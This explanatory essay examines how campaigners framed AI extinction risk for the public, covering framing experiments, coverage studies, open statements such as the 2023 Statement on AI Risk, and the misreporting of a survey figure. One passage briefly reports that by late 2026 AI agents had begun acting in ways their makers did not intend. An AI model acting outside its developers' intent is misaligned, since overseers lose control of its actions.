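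The post also relied on the illusory truth effect, the finding that people tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. It concluded that even articles debunking the danger would help. This is a stretch, because repetition should be just as effective at making "AI doom is science fiction" seem truer, and the companies had more money to spend on repetition. People may also still consider a statement unimportant even if it seems truer to them.

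Critics on the forum worried that audiences would hear what they called nearby messages instead of the intended one. A campaigner might say that AI is powerful and uncontrollable, and a national security official might hear only that it is powerful. One critic added that earlier warnings had helped inspire the leading AI companies. The post's author replied that "AI could kill all of humanity" is not a complicated message, and that staying silent did enormous harm. The author was right that the sentence is easy to pass on, as Doocy had just shown. But the reason for believing it and the policy that follows tend to get lost, and the critics cared about those.

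An AI researcher who had spent the previous year talking about the risk on Czech radio, television and podcasts took almost the opposite approach. He turned down most interview requests, and in those he accepted, he looked for a small, familiar version of each problem. Asked why people could not simply switch off a dangerous system, he said that shutting down the New York Stock Exchange would be practically impossible because too many people would defend it. Asked how AI might hurt anyone, he described a chimpanzee that does not understand what is happening when a tranquilliser dart hits it. He preferred talking about humanity losing control of its future to telling people that their children would die, partly because he doubted that frightened people think well about a technical problem.

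He thought the results were good, and that discussion in Czech was slightly more sensible than in English. Mistakes in Czech also did less damage, since a bad metaphor is unlikely to spread to other languages. That makes Czech media a good place to practise, but the results there are limited evidence of how an interview on American cable news would go.

Others feared that the push had succeeded too early. In a forum post, one researcher who thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years off imagined how the public would see the warnings in 2028. People would have experienced the benefits of AI and many of the ordinary harms but no catastrophe, so the alarm of 2023 would look silly just as the real danger approached. The post advised campaigners to admit that they did not know when dangerous AI would arrive, to avoid gloating, and to stop antagonising AI ethics researchers, who might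 well appear to have been right. Several readers replied that AI would keep doing startling things, so people were unlikely to conclude that the alarm had been baseless.

The replies have held up better so far. The feared embarrassment had not come by the autumn of 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves asking for a slowdown. The advice about dates was still sound, because a campaign that names a year can fail when that year passes.

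Another participant asked on the forum LessWrong why a field with twenty years' notice had no plans for when the public became interested. People replied that many in the field had expected a lone genius or a small team to build AGI in obscurity and lose control of it almost overnight, in which case public opinion would hardly matter. Some had discouraged popular outreach because they feared it would harm clear thinking. The field also had very few people. A former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute recalled that an attempt to design tests for public messages about extinction had received about a fifth of one junior person's time. Around 2019 the same researcher had proposed repairing relations with AI ethics researchers before the subject became famous, but nobody had been free to do it.

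Some people disputed that the field had been unprepared. The head of one safety group had sensed in 2022 that interest was about to surge, moved from technical work to outreach, and held back a finished paper for months so that it would come out after GPT-4. Others pointed to sympathetic newspaper articles and the British government's new spending on AI safety as results of two decades of groundwork. People who wanted the subject to be respectable could see this as good progress, but it was nearly worthless to anyone who believed that only a global halt would save anybody.

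### The argument and the experiments

The hurry behind all this activity came from a belief about timing, which people more often assumed than defended. It has three premises.

1. The public does not yet have a view about extinction risk from AI.
2. The first account to reach people sets the terms in which they think about it.
3. Anyone who arrives later has to dislodge that account, which is harder than getting in first.

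If all three premises are true, a few months of coverage in 2023 could be worth more than years of it later. But the argument does not favour quantity over accuracy, because if first impressions stick, campaigners should take great care over them. The post that recommended constant coverage instead reassured readers that a viewer who first met the subject as a joke would soon see three serious treatments of it. That is reasonable, but it contradicts the second premise.

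The essay *AI scares and changing public beliefs* is more consistent. It urges safety researchers to use the time "before the public's beliefs are solidified", and to speak gently, with humility and respect for the audience. It cites climate change as a warning, because about half of the American public grew more sceptical as the scientific evidence became stronger. It also argues that a speaker who claims 99 per cent certainty of doom does lasting harm, because busy people will not stay to hear the assumptions behind the figure and will decide that the speaker is crazy.

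The first premise is a weak description of 2023. People had been watching films about murderous machines for decades, and news organisations had been covering AI heavily for years. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) reviewed earlier research and found that reporting on AI began to rise steeply sometime between about 2014 and 2016. Most of the studies they reviewed judged the coverage positive overall, particularly about business, healthcare and education. Most newspaper readers therefore first read about AI as something useful. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that in 2023 few people held strong opinions about extinction from AI, and that those opinions did not yet follow party lines.

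Experimental evidence is less favorable to the second premise. The political scientists James Druckman and Dennis Chong tested it in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010). They gave people competing messages about the same policy, either together or at separate times. One policy was the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001, which a message could present as protection from terrorism or as a threat to civil liberties. When people received both messages at once, the effects roughly cancelled out. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the first had faded.

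Participants who formed a judgement as they read were an important exception. The experimenters could encourage this by asking them to consider how each statement affected their opinion. These people remembered their conclusion after they had forgotten the details, and it made them resist the later message. So the early-framing argument may hold for people who pay close attention, such as a legislator's adviser who has to take a position, but not for someone who half-hears a television segment. If so, the argument supports the careful private briefings of the years before 2023 better than it supports a rush for airtime.

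How quickly a frame fades is less settled. Sophie Lecheler and Claes de Vreese, who study political communication, showed people a framed news story and asked for their opinions again after a day, a week or two weeks. In *Getting Real* (2011), they reported that the effects were surprisingly persistent, especially among people with a moderate knowledge of politics. A later framing experiment with 1,324 participants found that repeating the same frame did not systematically strengthen its effect on opinion, which counts against a strategy that relies on the volume of coverage.

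None of these experiments ran for longer than a few weeks, whereas the early-framing argument is about effects over years. Outside a laboratory, people also keep hearing a frame, because journalists repeat it, politicians take sides over it, and officials write it into rules. A frame could last even if individuals forget it, because institutions keep repeating it.

### Nuclear power, modified food and the climate

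Nuclear power is an example of an early frame that eventually lost. The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani studied how American television news, magazines, cartoons and opinion columns covered it from 1945 to the 1980s. For more than twenty years, nearly all the coverage presented nuclear power as progress. This frame was so dominant that a partial meltdown at a reactor near Detroit in 1966 received little attention. In the 1970s, opponents argued that the industry was accountable to nobody or had built something it could not control. When a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, journalists could draw on those arguments, and the accident became one of the biggest stories of the year.

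So the first frame did have a long-lasting advantage. Ending it took organised opposition and a serious accident, and the opposition began before the accident.

The opposite happened with genetically modified food in the United States. In May 1992 the Food and Drug Administration decided to treat foods from modified plants much like any others, judging the product rather than the method used to make it. Within weeks an English professor, Paul Lewis, coined "Frankenfood" in a letter to *The New York Times*. The word spread around the world and became popular with European campaigners. But the official frame held in American law for decades, and Congress did not require companies to disclose modified ingredients until 2016. The two frames appeared almost together, so being first cannot explain the difference, but only the official one had a government agency behind it.

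Daniel Stone, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *International AI Narratives Research* (2024) that scientists had understood the warming of the atmosphere for well over a century before the public took much notice, and that people began to grasp it when the NASA scientist James Hansen spoke to Congress about the greenhouse effect in 1988. Stone credits much of this to the metaphor, which gave people a picture of the cause and is still in use. Yet Americans later divided by party over climate change, and climate policy was not protected by the fact that nearly everyone had come to know what a greenhouse gas was.

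Together, the three cases suggest that an early frame lasts when some institution has a reason to keep using it. But they are a poor sample because they are all famous, and technologies whose first frames disappeared without dispute tend to be forgotten.

### What happened to AI news

In spring 2023 the campaigners had the press's attention. Ryazanov and his colleagues collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it, a little more than sixfold, although they report a tenfold increase in their abstract.

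Ryazanov and colleagues then used software to label the kinds of situation that each sentence about AI described, such as someone making a statement or giving a warning. Language of warning took up three times as large a share as it had before ChatGPT. The proportion of articles with at least one phrase about danger rose only from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. AI's role in the danger changed more. Two people independently read 200 sentences about danger from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other found a rise from 31 to 67.5 per cent. Before ChatGPT, AI appeared in more of these sentences as a protection against some danger, or as neither clearly harmful nor helpful.

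The researchers attribute the change chiefly to particular abuses, such as fraudulent emails and cheating in exams, so most of it was not about extinction. Broad or unspecified threats came second, though they roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent of the sentences by one reader's count. In Robert Entman's terms, a sentence about "AI risks" that does not name the risk is a very incomplete frame, because it gives a problem but no cause or remedy. Readers can take it to mean robots or deepfakes.

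The study cannot separate the campaign's effect on coverage from that of the chatbots themselves. Its data end on 31 May 2023, so only the last two of the twelve months followed the pause letter. Those months also included the first half of a busy period for chatbot releases. The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which put extinction into many headlines, came out the day before the data end. The articles came from Google searches, which may favour recent material.

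Evidence from Sweden supports the same conclusion. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), coders sorted Swedish articles by the kind of risk central to their argument. After ChatGPT's release, the number of articles about short-term risks grew most and the number about long-term risks grew modestly, while the majority made no central argument about risk. Coverage of long-term risks included some strong language, such as an accusation that leading AI companies were playing Russian roulette, but a Swedish reader in 2023 would have seen many more articles about what AI was already doing.

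Politicians and companies had their own frame. Stone examined about 300,000 words on AI from Britain, the European Union and the United States, much of it from committee hearings. Industry speakers kept describing AI development as a race, with a prize at the end and rivals close behind. This frame allows for rules that keep the competition fair, but it discourages people from asking whether to compete at all. Advocates and academics used a jumble of images, including weather, monsters and war. Stone argues that talk of war helped the companies because it conveyed enormous stakes without naming an enemy. In Stone's account, the public assumed the enemy was a foreign state, so a national champion in the race looked like the answer.

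Stone infers from the consistency of the companies' language that they chose it deliberately, which is plausible, but a collection of speeches can't prove it. The sample of the public consisted of social media comments, whose writers are not typical voters. Even so, the finding fits what governments did next. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, with loss of control on the agenda. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, the series had dropped "safety" from its title, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The campaigners' account of the danger had reached ministers early and forcefully, but within two years the idea of an AI race had largely displaced it at the summits.

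That counts against the strong form of the early-framing argument, at least for political leaders. A weaker form still holds, and nuclear power is the model for it. Opponents who spent the 1970s describing nuclear power as out of control did not win the argument immediately, but reporters already knew their account when a reactor failed. By the time extinction risk returned to the news in September 2026, AI agents had begun to behave in ways their makers had not intended. Reporters who covered those incidents already had some idea of what a pause was and why someone might ask for one.

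## Short public statements with famous signatures

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement calling on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a "global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

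David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told Canadian members of parliament that he had initiated the statement. He said that human extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers had feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

### Why it was one sentence

The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to make fears of extinction from AI easier to voice and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts had them. Something is common knowledge when people know it and also know that the others know it. In 2022, a professor who worried about extinction could easily assume that nobody else in the department did, while a colleague with the same worry assumed the same thing. A public list of names shows both of them that other experts are worried too.

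Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, made the same point to the *New York Times*, saying that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had admitted their worries only in private.

Hendrycks left policy out of the statement because he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and what to do about them. He said a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Columbia Journalism Review (2023) wrote that the signatories stopped at 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, supported government licences for makers of the largest models. Anyone who thought licences would mainly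 protect OpenAI would not have signed a statement calling for them.

In Robert Entman's terms, the signatories defined a problem and did little else. They named no cause and nobody responsible, and calling the problem a "global priority" committed no one to any particular action. The heads of three companies competing to build the technology could therefore sign without promising to change anything.

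In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He observed that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, so it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. He also argued that countries had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, which gave him an example of governments restraining a dangerous technology.

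The statement conspicuously omitted climate change, and readers discussed the omission on the Effective Altruism Forum under the center's announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*. One was surprised, because climate change seemed to be the only major risk the world was handling well, and treating AI like pandemics was not very reassuring. Others thought the omission was shrewd because they expected the American left to take a comparison as belittling climate change, and the American right to take it as proof that AI risk was as fake as they considered climate change. These were readers' guesses, not the center's stated reasons. A reader of the same announcement on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, objected to the nuclear comparison, arguing that nuclear war could not kill everyone and so was a lesser danger.

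### How the center collected the names

Hendrycks explained the method on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*. He had kept track of what prominent people in AI thought about its risks. He judged that some would sign without knowing that any of their friends had, others would need to see two or three friends on the list, and some would need seven. He approached them in that order over about a month. He thought the effort would have failed completely if he had emailed everybody at once.

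Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely, was among the first people to see the text. It then reached the AI companies, where some employees also signed it.

The center checked each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the embarrassment of false names but was slow. One forum commenter complained that the center had published no new signatures since at least the day before the launch, so even a famous person who signed at a supporter's request would not appear on the list. The same commenter pointed out that academics would mainly want to know who else at their own university had signed, since few of them were likely to work with Hinton. The list did not yet give those academics the common knowledge the center had promised.

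### Coverage and official reaction

Elon Musk, whose name had led much of the coverage of the two earlier letters, did not sign. One forum reader assumed his signature could have doubled the publicity, and another guessed that the Center for AI Safety had not asked him because he was too controversial. The statement got wide coverage anyway. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* listed the *New York Times*, CNN, Fox News, Bloomberg and the BBC among the outlets that reported it.

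The Center for AI Safety headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn", but editors preferred to emphasize the executives. The *New York Times* attributed the warning to "industry leaders", and the German broadcaster DW titled its story *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). *Popular Science*, which had mocked reporters over the 2015 letter, was openly suspicious of the new warning in *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*.

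The executives who signed were more newsworthy than the professors, because a warning that a product might kill everyone is much more surprising when it comes from a manufacturer. But their signatures also made the statement look like a corporate project. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the top comments accused the companies of seeking rules that would keep out competitors. Supporters replied that most of the signatories were academics, which was missing from those headlines.

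Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". In June he announced the AI safety summit that Britain held that November. He had been meeting the heads of the AI companies before the statement came out, so it probably helped an effort already under way. The center also pointed to a new White House research plan that mentioned existential risk from AGI, and contrasted it with the laughter in the briefing room two months earlier. But the statement cannot have caused the plan, because the White House had published it on 23 May, a week before the statement.

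Brevity helped most clearly in September, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole sentence aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament. The pause letter was too long for that. A safety advocate who often speaks to officials and business leaders wrote on the Alignment Forum that they showed the full text, with a selection of signatories, on a slide in almost every talk.

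### What later statements asked for

Campaigners went on using public statements with striking lists of signatories, but they changed the demand and the kind of person who signed.

| Statement | What the signatories wanted | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | More than 350 at first, mainly scientists and AI executives |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 50,000, from scientists to royalty and politicians of both left and right |
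| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Shared principles for keeping humans in charge of AI | About 40 organisations, including unions and religious groups, as well as individuals |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | American support for an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies |
| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | Public recognition that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" | More than 1,000 within a week, from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development |

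The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. At about 30 words, it was nearly as short as the 2023 sentence, but it made a real demand for a prohibition that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, described a varied group of signatories. They included Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates, a papal adviser and the musician will.i.am. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

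The press again led with the most famous name. Bloomberg's headline was *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Signatories disagreed about whether "ban" was a fair word. In the institute's own press release, Max Tegmark said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence, while Stuart Russell said a few paragraphs later that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Both men could honestly sign the same sentence and still explain it to reporters differently.

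That looseness drew the main criticism. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the Trump White House on AI, argued that nobody would enjoy signing any concrete version of the proposal. He thought enforcing it would take a global body with more or less unchecked power. He also did not see how existing AI research could continue in practice if nobody was allowed to build a superintelligence until somebody had shown it to be safe. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

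The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters demanded a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour restrictions were far easier to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent, arguing that people can work out plans once they know others share the aim. Ball then said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply opposed superintelligence for ever. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that the organisers added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

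Tegmark is right that a movement can state a goal before it has drafted a law, but Ball has the stronger argument on one point. Campaigners against child labour could see when a factory stopped employing children, whereas there is no agreed way to tell that a system is about to become superintelligent. A single sentence is too short to settle that question, so the dispute was bound to follow once the sentence contained a demand.

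People who fully agree with a statement may also refuse to sign it. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, came from campaigners circulating another one-sentence statement among alignment researchers. Some researchers objected to an ambiguous term, while others wanted their main concern mentioned or worried that the ban might be permanent. The campaigners conceded that a single sentence "is not a good tool for thinking" and argued that its purpose was to get people to read better ones. They could not easily change the wording, because they would have had to ask every existing signatory to approve the new version. One commenter thought they should have asked the researchers they most wanted what they would be willing to sign before drafting the text.

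For *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), organisers recruited groups as well as individuals. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. A union has members, staff and lobbyists, so its support can outlast a day's headlines, while Prince Harry's probably cannot. The drawback is that "keeping humans in charge" can mean protecting actors from digital copies or preventing extinction, and a legislator lobbied by the actors' union may hear only about digital copies.

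The AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 were a much narrower group with a much more technical request. Their advantage over the celebrities as messengers was that they worked on the systems in question and were asking for a way to slow their own employers. The word "pace" also spread. Dario Amodei called a later essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", and critics used the phrase in their own headlines. "Pace" was easier for a chief executive to adopt than "pause", perhaps because a company can pace itself without stopping.

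In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety published a statement criticizing the company. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had signed the center's one-sentence statement in 2023. The Next Web reported that the new signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Unlike the 2023 statement, this one blamed a specific company. But safety researchers who signed may think Anthropic is reckless, while signatories who want faster development may think it is hypocritical, so readers cannot tell from the signatures which fault the company should correct.

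The press can quote a short statement in full, and a varied list of signatories makes it hard for either party to dismiss them as the other side's friends. But a short statement tells the public less about what the signatories believe. Readers of the 2023 statement learned that Hinton and Altman both took extinction seriously, but not whether either of them would slow down to avoid it. Adding a demand makes the signatories' views clearer but drives some of them away, often the ones with the power to meet the demand. A bad demand can also hurt other campaigns. Mowshowitz was at first glad that the 2023 pause letter existed, but he came to think it had weakened the center's later one-sentence statement, because opponents spent years accusing anyone worried about AI of wanting that pause.

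### The distraction critique

The best-known critics of these statements object to their focus on extinction, which they think distracts from the harms AI does now.

In their reply to the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell traced the harms of AI to the acts of people and companies. They objected to language that presents "powerful digital minds" as the danger and leaves out the companies. The harms they listed were the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without permission, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called for transparency, accountability and protection for workers. The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" is a good example of the language they objected to, since no company appears in it.

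Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that the real dangers were wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and that talk of AI ending humanity was hype.

Mitchell, who had led Google's AI ethics team with Gebru, thinks future systems could cause harm. In 2025 she and three colleagues argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, because people face greater risks as they hand over more control. Mitchell starts from what a system does and who controls it, and reaches a restriction that many safety researchers would also support.

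Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, matched each danger in the pause letter with a more immediate problem. The signatories feared floods of deliberate propaganda and machines taking every job, while Narayanan and Kapoor worried about people relying on tools that get things wrong and companies using artists' work without paying for it. They also thought the extinction frame led to bad policy, because people who imagine AI as something like plutonium will try to confine it to a few trusted companies, which increases those companies' power. After the one-sentence statement appeared, Narayanan and two co-authors recommended institutions that reduce existing harms and are ready for new ones as people learn more.

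*Big bang, low bar*, an essay that defends taking existential risk seriously, quotes an editorial from the journal *Nature* that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive. The editorial called for serious discussion of actual risks instead.

The Center for AI Safety replied that some remedies address both concerns. In its newsletter, it endorsed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, to make developers legally liable for harm and to let people override an AI system's decisions. This is a fair answer for many harms but a weaker one for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. The critics could also reply that the center endorsed these remedies in a newsletter rather than in the extinction statement that reached the front pages.

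### Testing it on readers

The charge of distraction is partly a prediction about the public, and two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested that prediction. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

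Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. Each group read about only one topic: existential threats, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

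The headlines about existential threats increased fear of those threats, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The same headlines also slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third. If the distraction critique were right about readers, the headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms. The increase of 0.12 was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

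One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction this fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In the third experiment, which was larger and asked each participant to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The earlier drop was probably a fluke, but the critics predicted this kind of effect, so another replication would be useful.

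Regardless of what they had read, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. Emma Hoes summarised the finding for the University of Zurich in more cautious terms than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is much less informative about competition for front-page space and legislative hearing time, because participants could rate two risks equally high, while editors and committees have to choose. Participants also read the headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage.

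### Which risks the news covers

Extinction's share of news coverage is not large, which suggests that it has not crowded out other harms. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published in six countries from January 2022 to October 2024. They used an AI model to extract the harms mentioned in 12,385 of them and sort these into seven categories, after checking its output against their own coding of a sample. In American outlets, 37.3 per cent of articles covered social, economic or environmental harm, and 31.1 per cent covered malicious use. Only 20 per cent covered failures of AI safety, a category that includes both loss of control and ordinary unreliability.

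The same three researchers looked for existential risk more directly in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers 27 countries. Existential risk came fifth of six categories, ahead only of environmental risk. Societal risks came first, followed by legal and rights-related ones. The two studies cover the same months and use the same news database, so they don't independently confirm each other, and both leave out most paywalled articles. But their findings are consistent with the Swedish figures and the count of danger phrases after ChatGPT's release.

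The researchers also found that outlets with different politics described different dangers under the same label. On AI safety, right-wing American outlets wrote about machines that might annihilate humankind, while left-wing ones wrote about how easily users could get round ChatGPT's guardrails. Right-wing outlets covered discrimination and toxic content in 36.1 per cent of their articles, compared with 24.9 per cent for left-wing outlets. Much of that coverage accused AI of bias against conservatives, which is not what Gebru and Bender meant when they asked reporters to look at present harms.

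Counts like these cannot show what editors would have printed if nobody had talked about extinction. They also do not measure prominence, and a statement signed by the heads of three AI companies may influence a minister more than a hundred articles about chatbot errors would.

The evidence is mixed on whether concern about extinction pushed other AI issues off governments' agendas. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, but it also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. The critics had a stronger case in Britain. Just before Sunak's summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals complained in an open letter that he had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The summit had room for few guests, and its organisers had chosen to focus on the most advanced systems.

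Funding is even harder to judge, because the answer depends on what donors would have done otherwise. Some philanthropists who fund research on extinction came to it from a general interest in saving lives, and without that research to fund, they might have been more likely to buy malaria nets than to pay for an audit of facial recognition. Government research budgets are different, since money for one kind of AI research may well be taken from another kind.

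Campaign groups have become less inclined to treat the two concerns as competing. The consumer group Public Citizen and the Center for Countering Digital Hate endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in 2026, as did PauseAI and ControlAI.

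## A survey figure and a date made for headlines

Readers can learn from a list of famous signatures who is worried about extinction, but not how likely the signatories think it is. Two other efforts supplied numbers. In spring 2023, a pair of technology critics told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. Two years later, a small group of forecasters published a story about the arrival of superintelligence with 2027 in its title. Reporters readily used both numbers, but both needed more explanation than would fit in a headline.

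### "The A.I. Dilemma"

The technology critics were Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit best known for its part in *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about social media. Harris later said on the podcast Making Sense that in January 2023 they interviewed about 100 leading people in AI, turned the interviews into a presentation and took it to New York, Washington and San Francisco. A podcast version, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), came out on 24 March, ten days after GPT-4. They wanted to close the gap between "splashy CEO presentations" and what people inside the laboratories were telling them.

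Harris and Raskin began *The AI Dilemma* by asking the audience to imagine a call from Robert Oppenheimer in 1944 about a secret project that was about to change the world. They then cited a survey figure, saying that half of AI researchers believed there was a 10 per cent or greater chance "that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI".

For television, they added an analogy. Raskin asked the NBC presenter Lester Holt to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 per cent chance of crashing and killing everyone. "Leave me at the gate!" Holt replied, according to a transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Video Link*. Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari opened a *New York Times* article with the same analogy that month.

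The comparison works because it turns an abstract probability into a familiar decision, but it also gives the number unearned authority. Aircraft engineers can draw on test flights and crash records, while no such records exist for superintelligent machines. A flight also ends within hours, whereas the survey question had no deadline, so a researcher could answer 10 per cent while thinking of the twenty-third century. Journalists still use the comparison. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving similar odds for the next generation of aircraft, though it also explained that a 10 per cent estimate inside a laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

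### Eighty-one people

The figure came from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that studies the future of AI. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group emailed about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, the year before. It received 738 responses (17 per cent), some of them partial.

Most respondents never saw the question behind the slogan. To fit more questions into a short survey, AI Impacts gave many of them to only a random subset of respondents. It asked one subset for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 162 people answered, and that their median answer was 10 per cent.

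The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. A median of 10 per cent means that at least half of the 162 people, or 81, answered 10 per cent or more, and these are the "50% of AI researchers". They were about 11 per cent of everyone who responded and 2 per cent of everyone invited, but those smaller percentages are misleading too, because most of the others never had the chance to answer.

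Harris and Raskin changed the survey result in two ways when they presented it on stage. They described the respondents as AI researchers in general, though the survey's respondents were authors from two conferences who had answered an email. They also left out disempowerment, which could mean a future in which billions of people live comfortably under machines they cannot overrule. The newspaper article restored that phrase but attributed the result to the survey's more than 700 respondents.

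They had also picked the most alarming of three available results. Another subset of 149 people had answered a broader question, about AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment by any route, and their median was 5 per cent. It looks illogical that the broader question got a lower figure, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be noise between two small groups, or come from people's tendency to find a more specific story more likely.

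A third question went to everyone. Respondents had to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was again 5 per cent. A quarter of respondents gave it zero, and 48 per cent gave it at least 10 per cent. A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 14 per cent. On average, respondents put 50 per cent on the two good outcomes and 31 per cent on the two bad ones.

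Nearly half of the researchers who replied saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. That statement is accurate and only slightly longer than the version in the talk, so it could have served as the slogan. NBC's viewers heard almost exactly that.

Headline writers simplified the number further. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* left out the 10 per cent. Read literally, that is a weaker claim, since anyone who gives a probability above zero thinks AI could cause extinction, but it sounds more frightening. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, about the group's next survey, presented the median as the researchers' joint conclusion. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, AI Impacts had warned about another misreading, that 5 per cent of researchers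 expect disaster.

### Who answers a survey about the future

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, checked the claim in April 2023 in *Do half of AI researchers believe that there's a 10% chance AI will kill us all?* She pointed out how few people had answered the question and doubted that their estimates meant much, since nobody knew how they had arrived at them.

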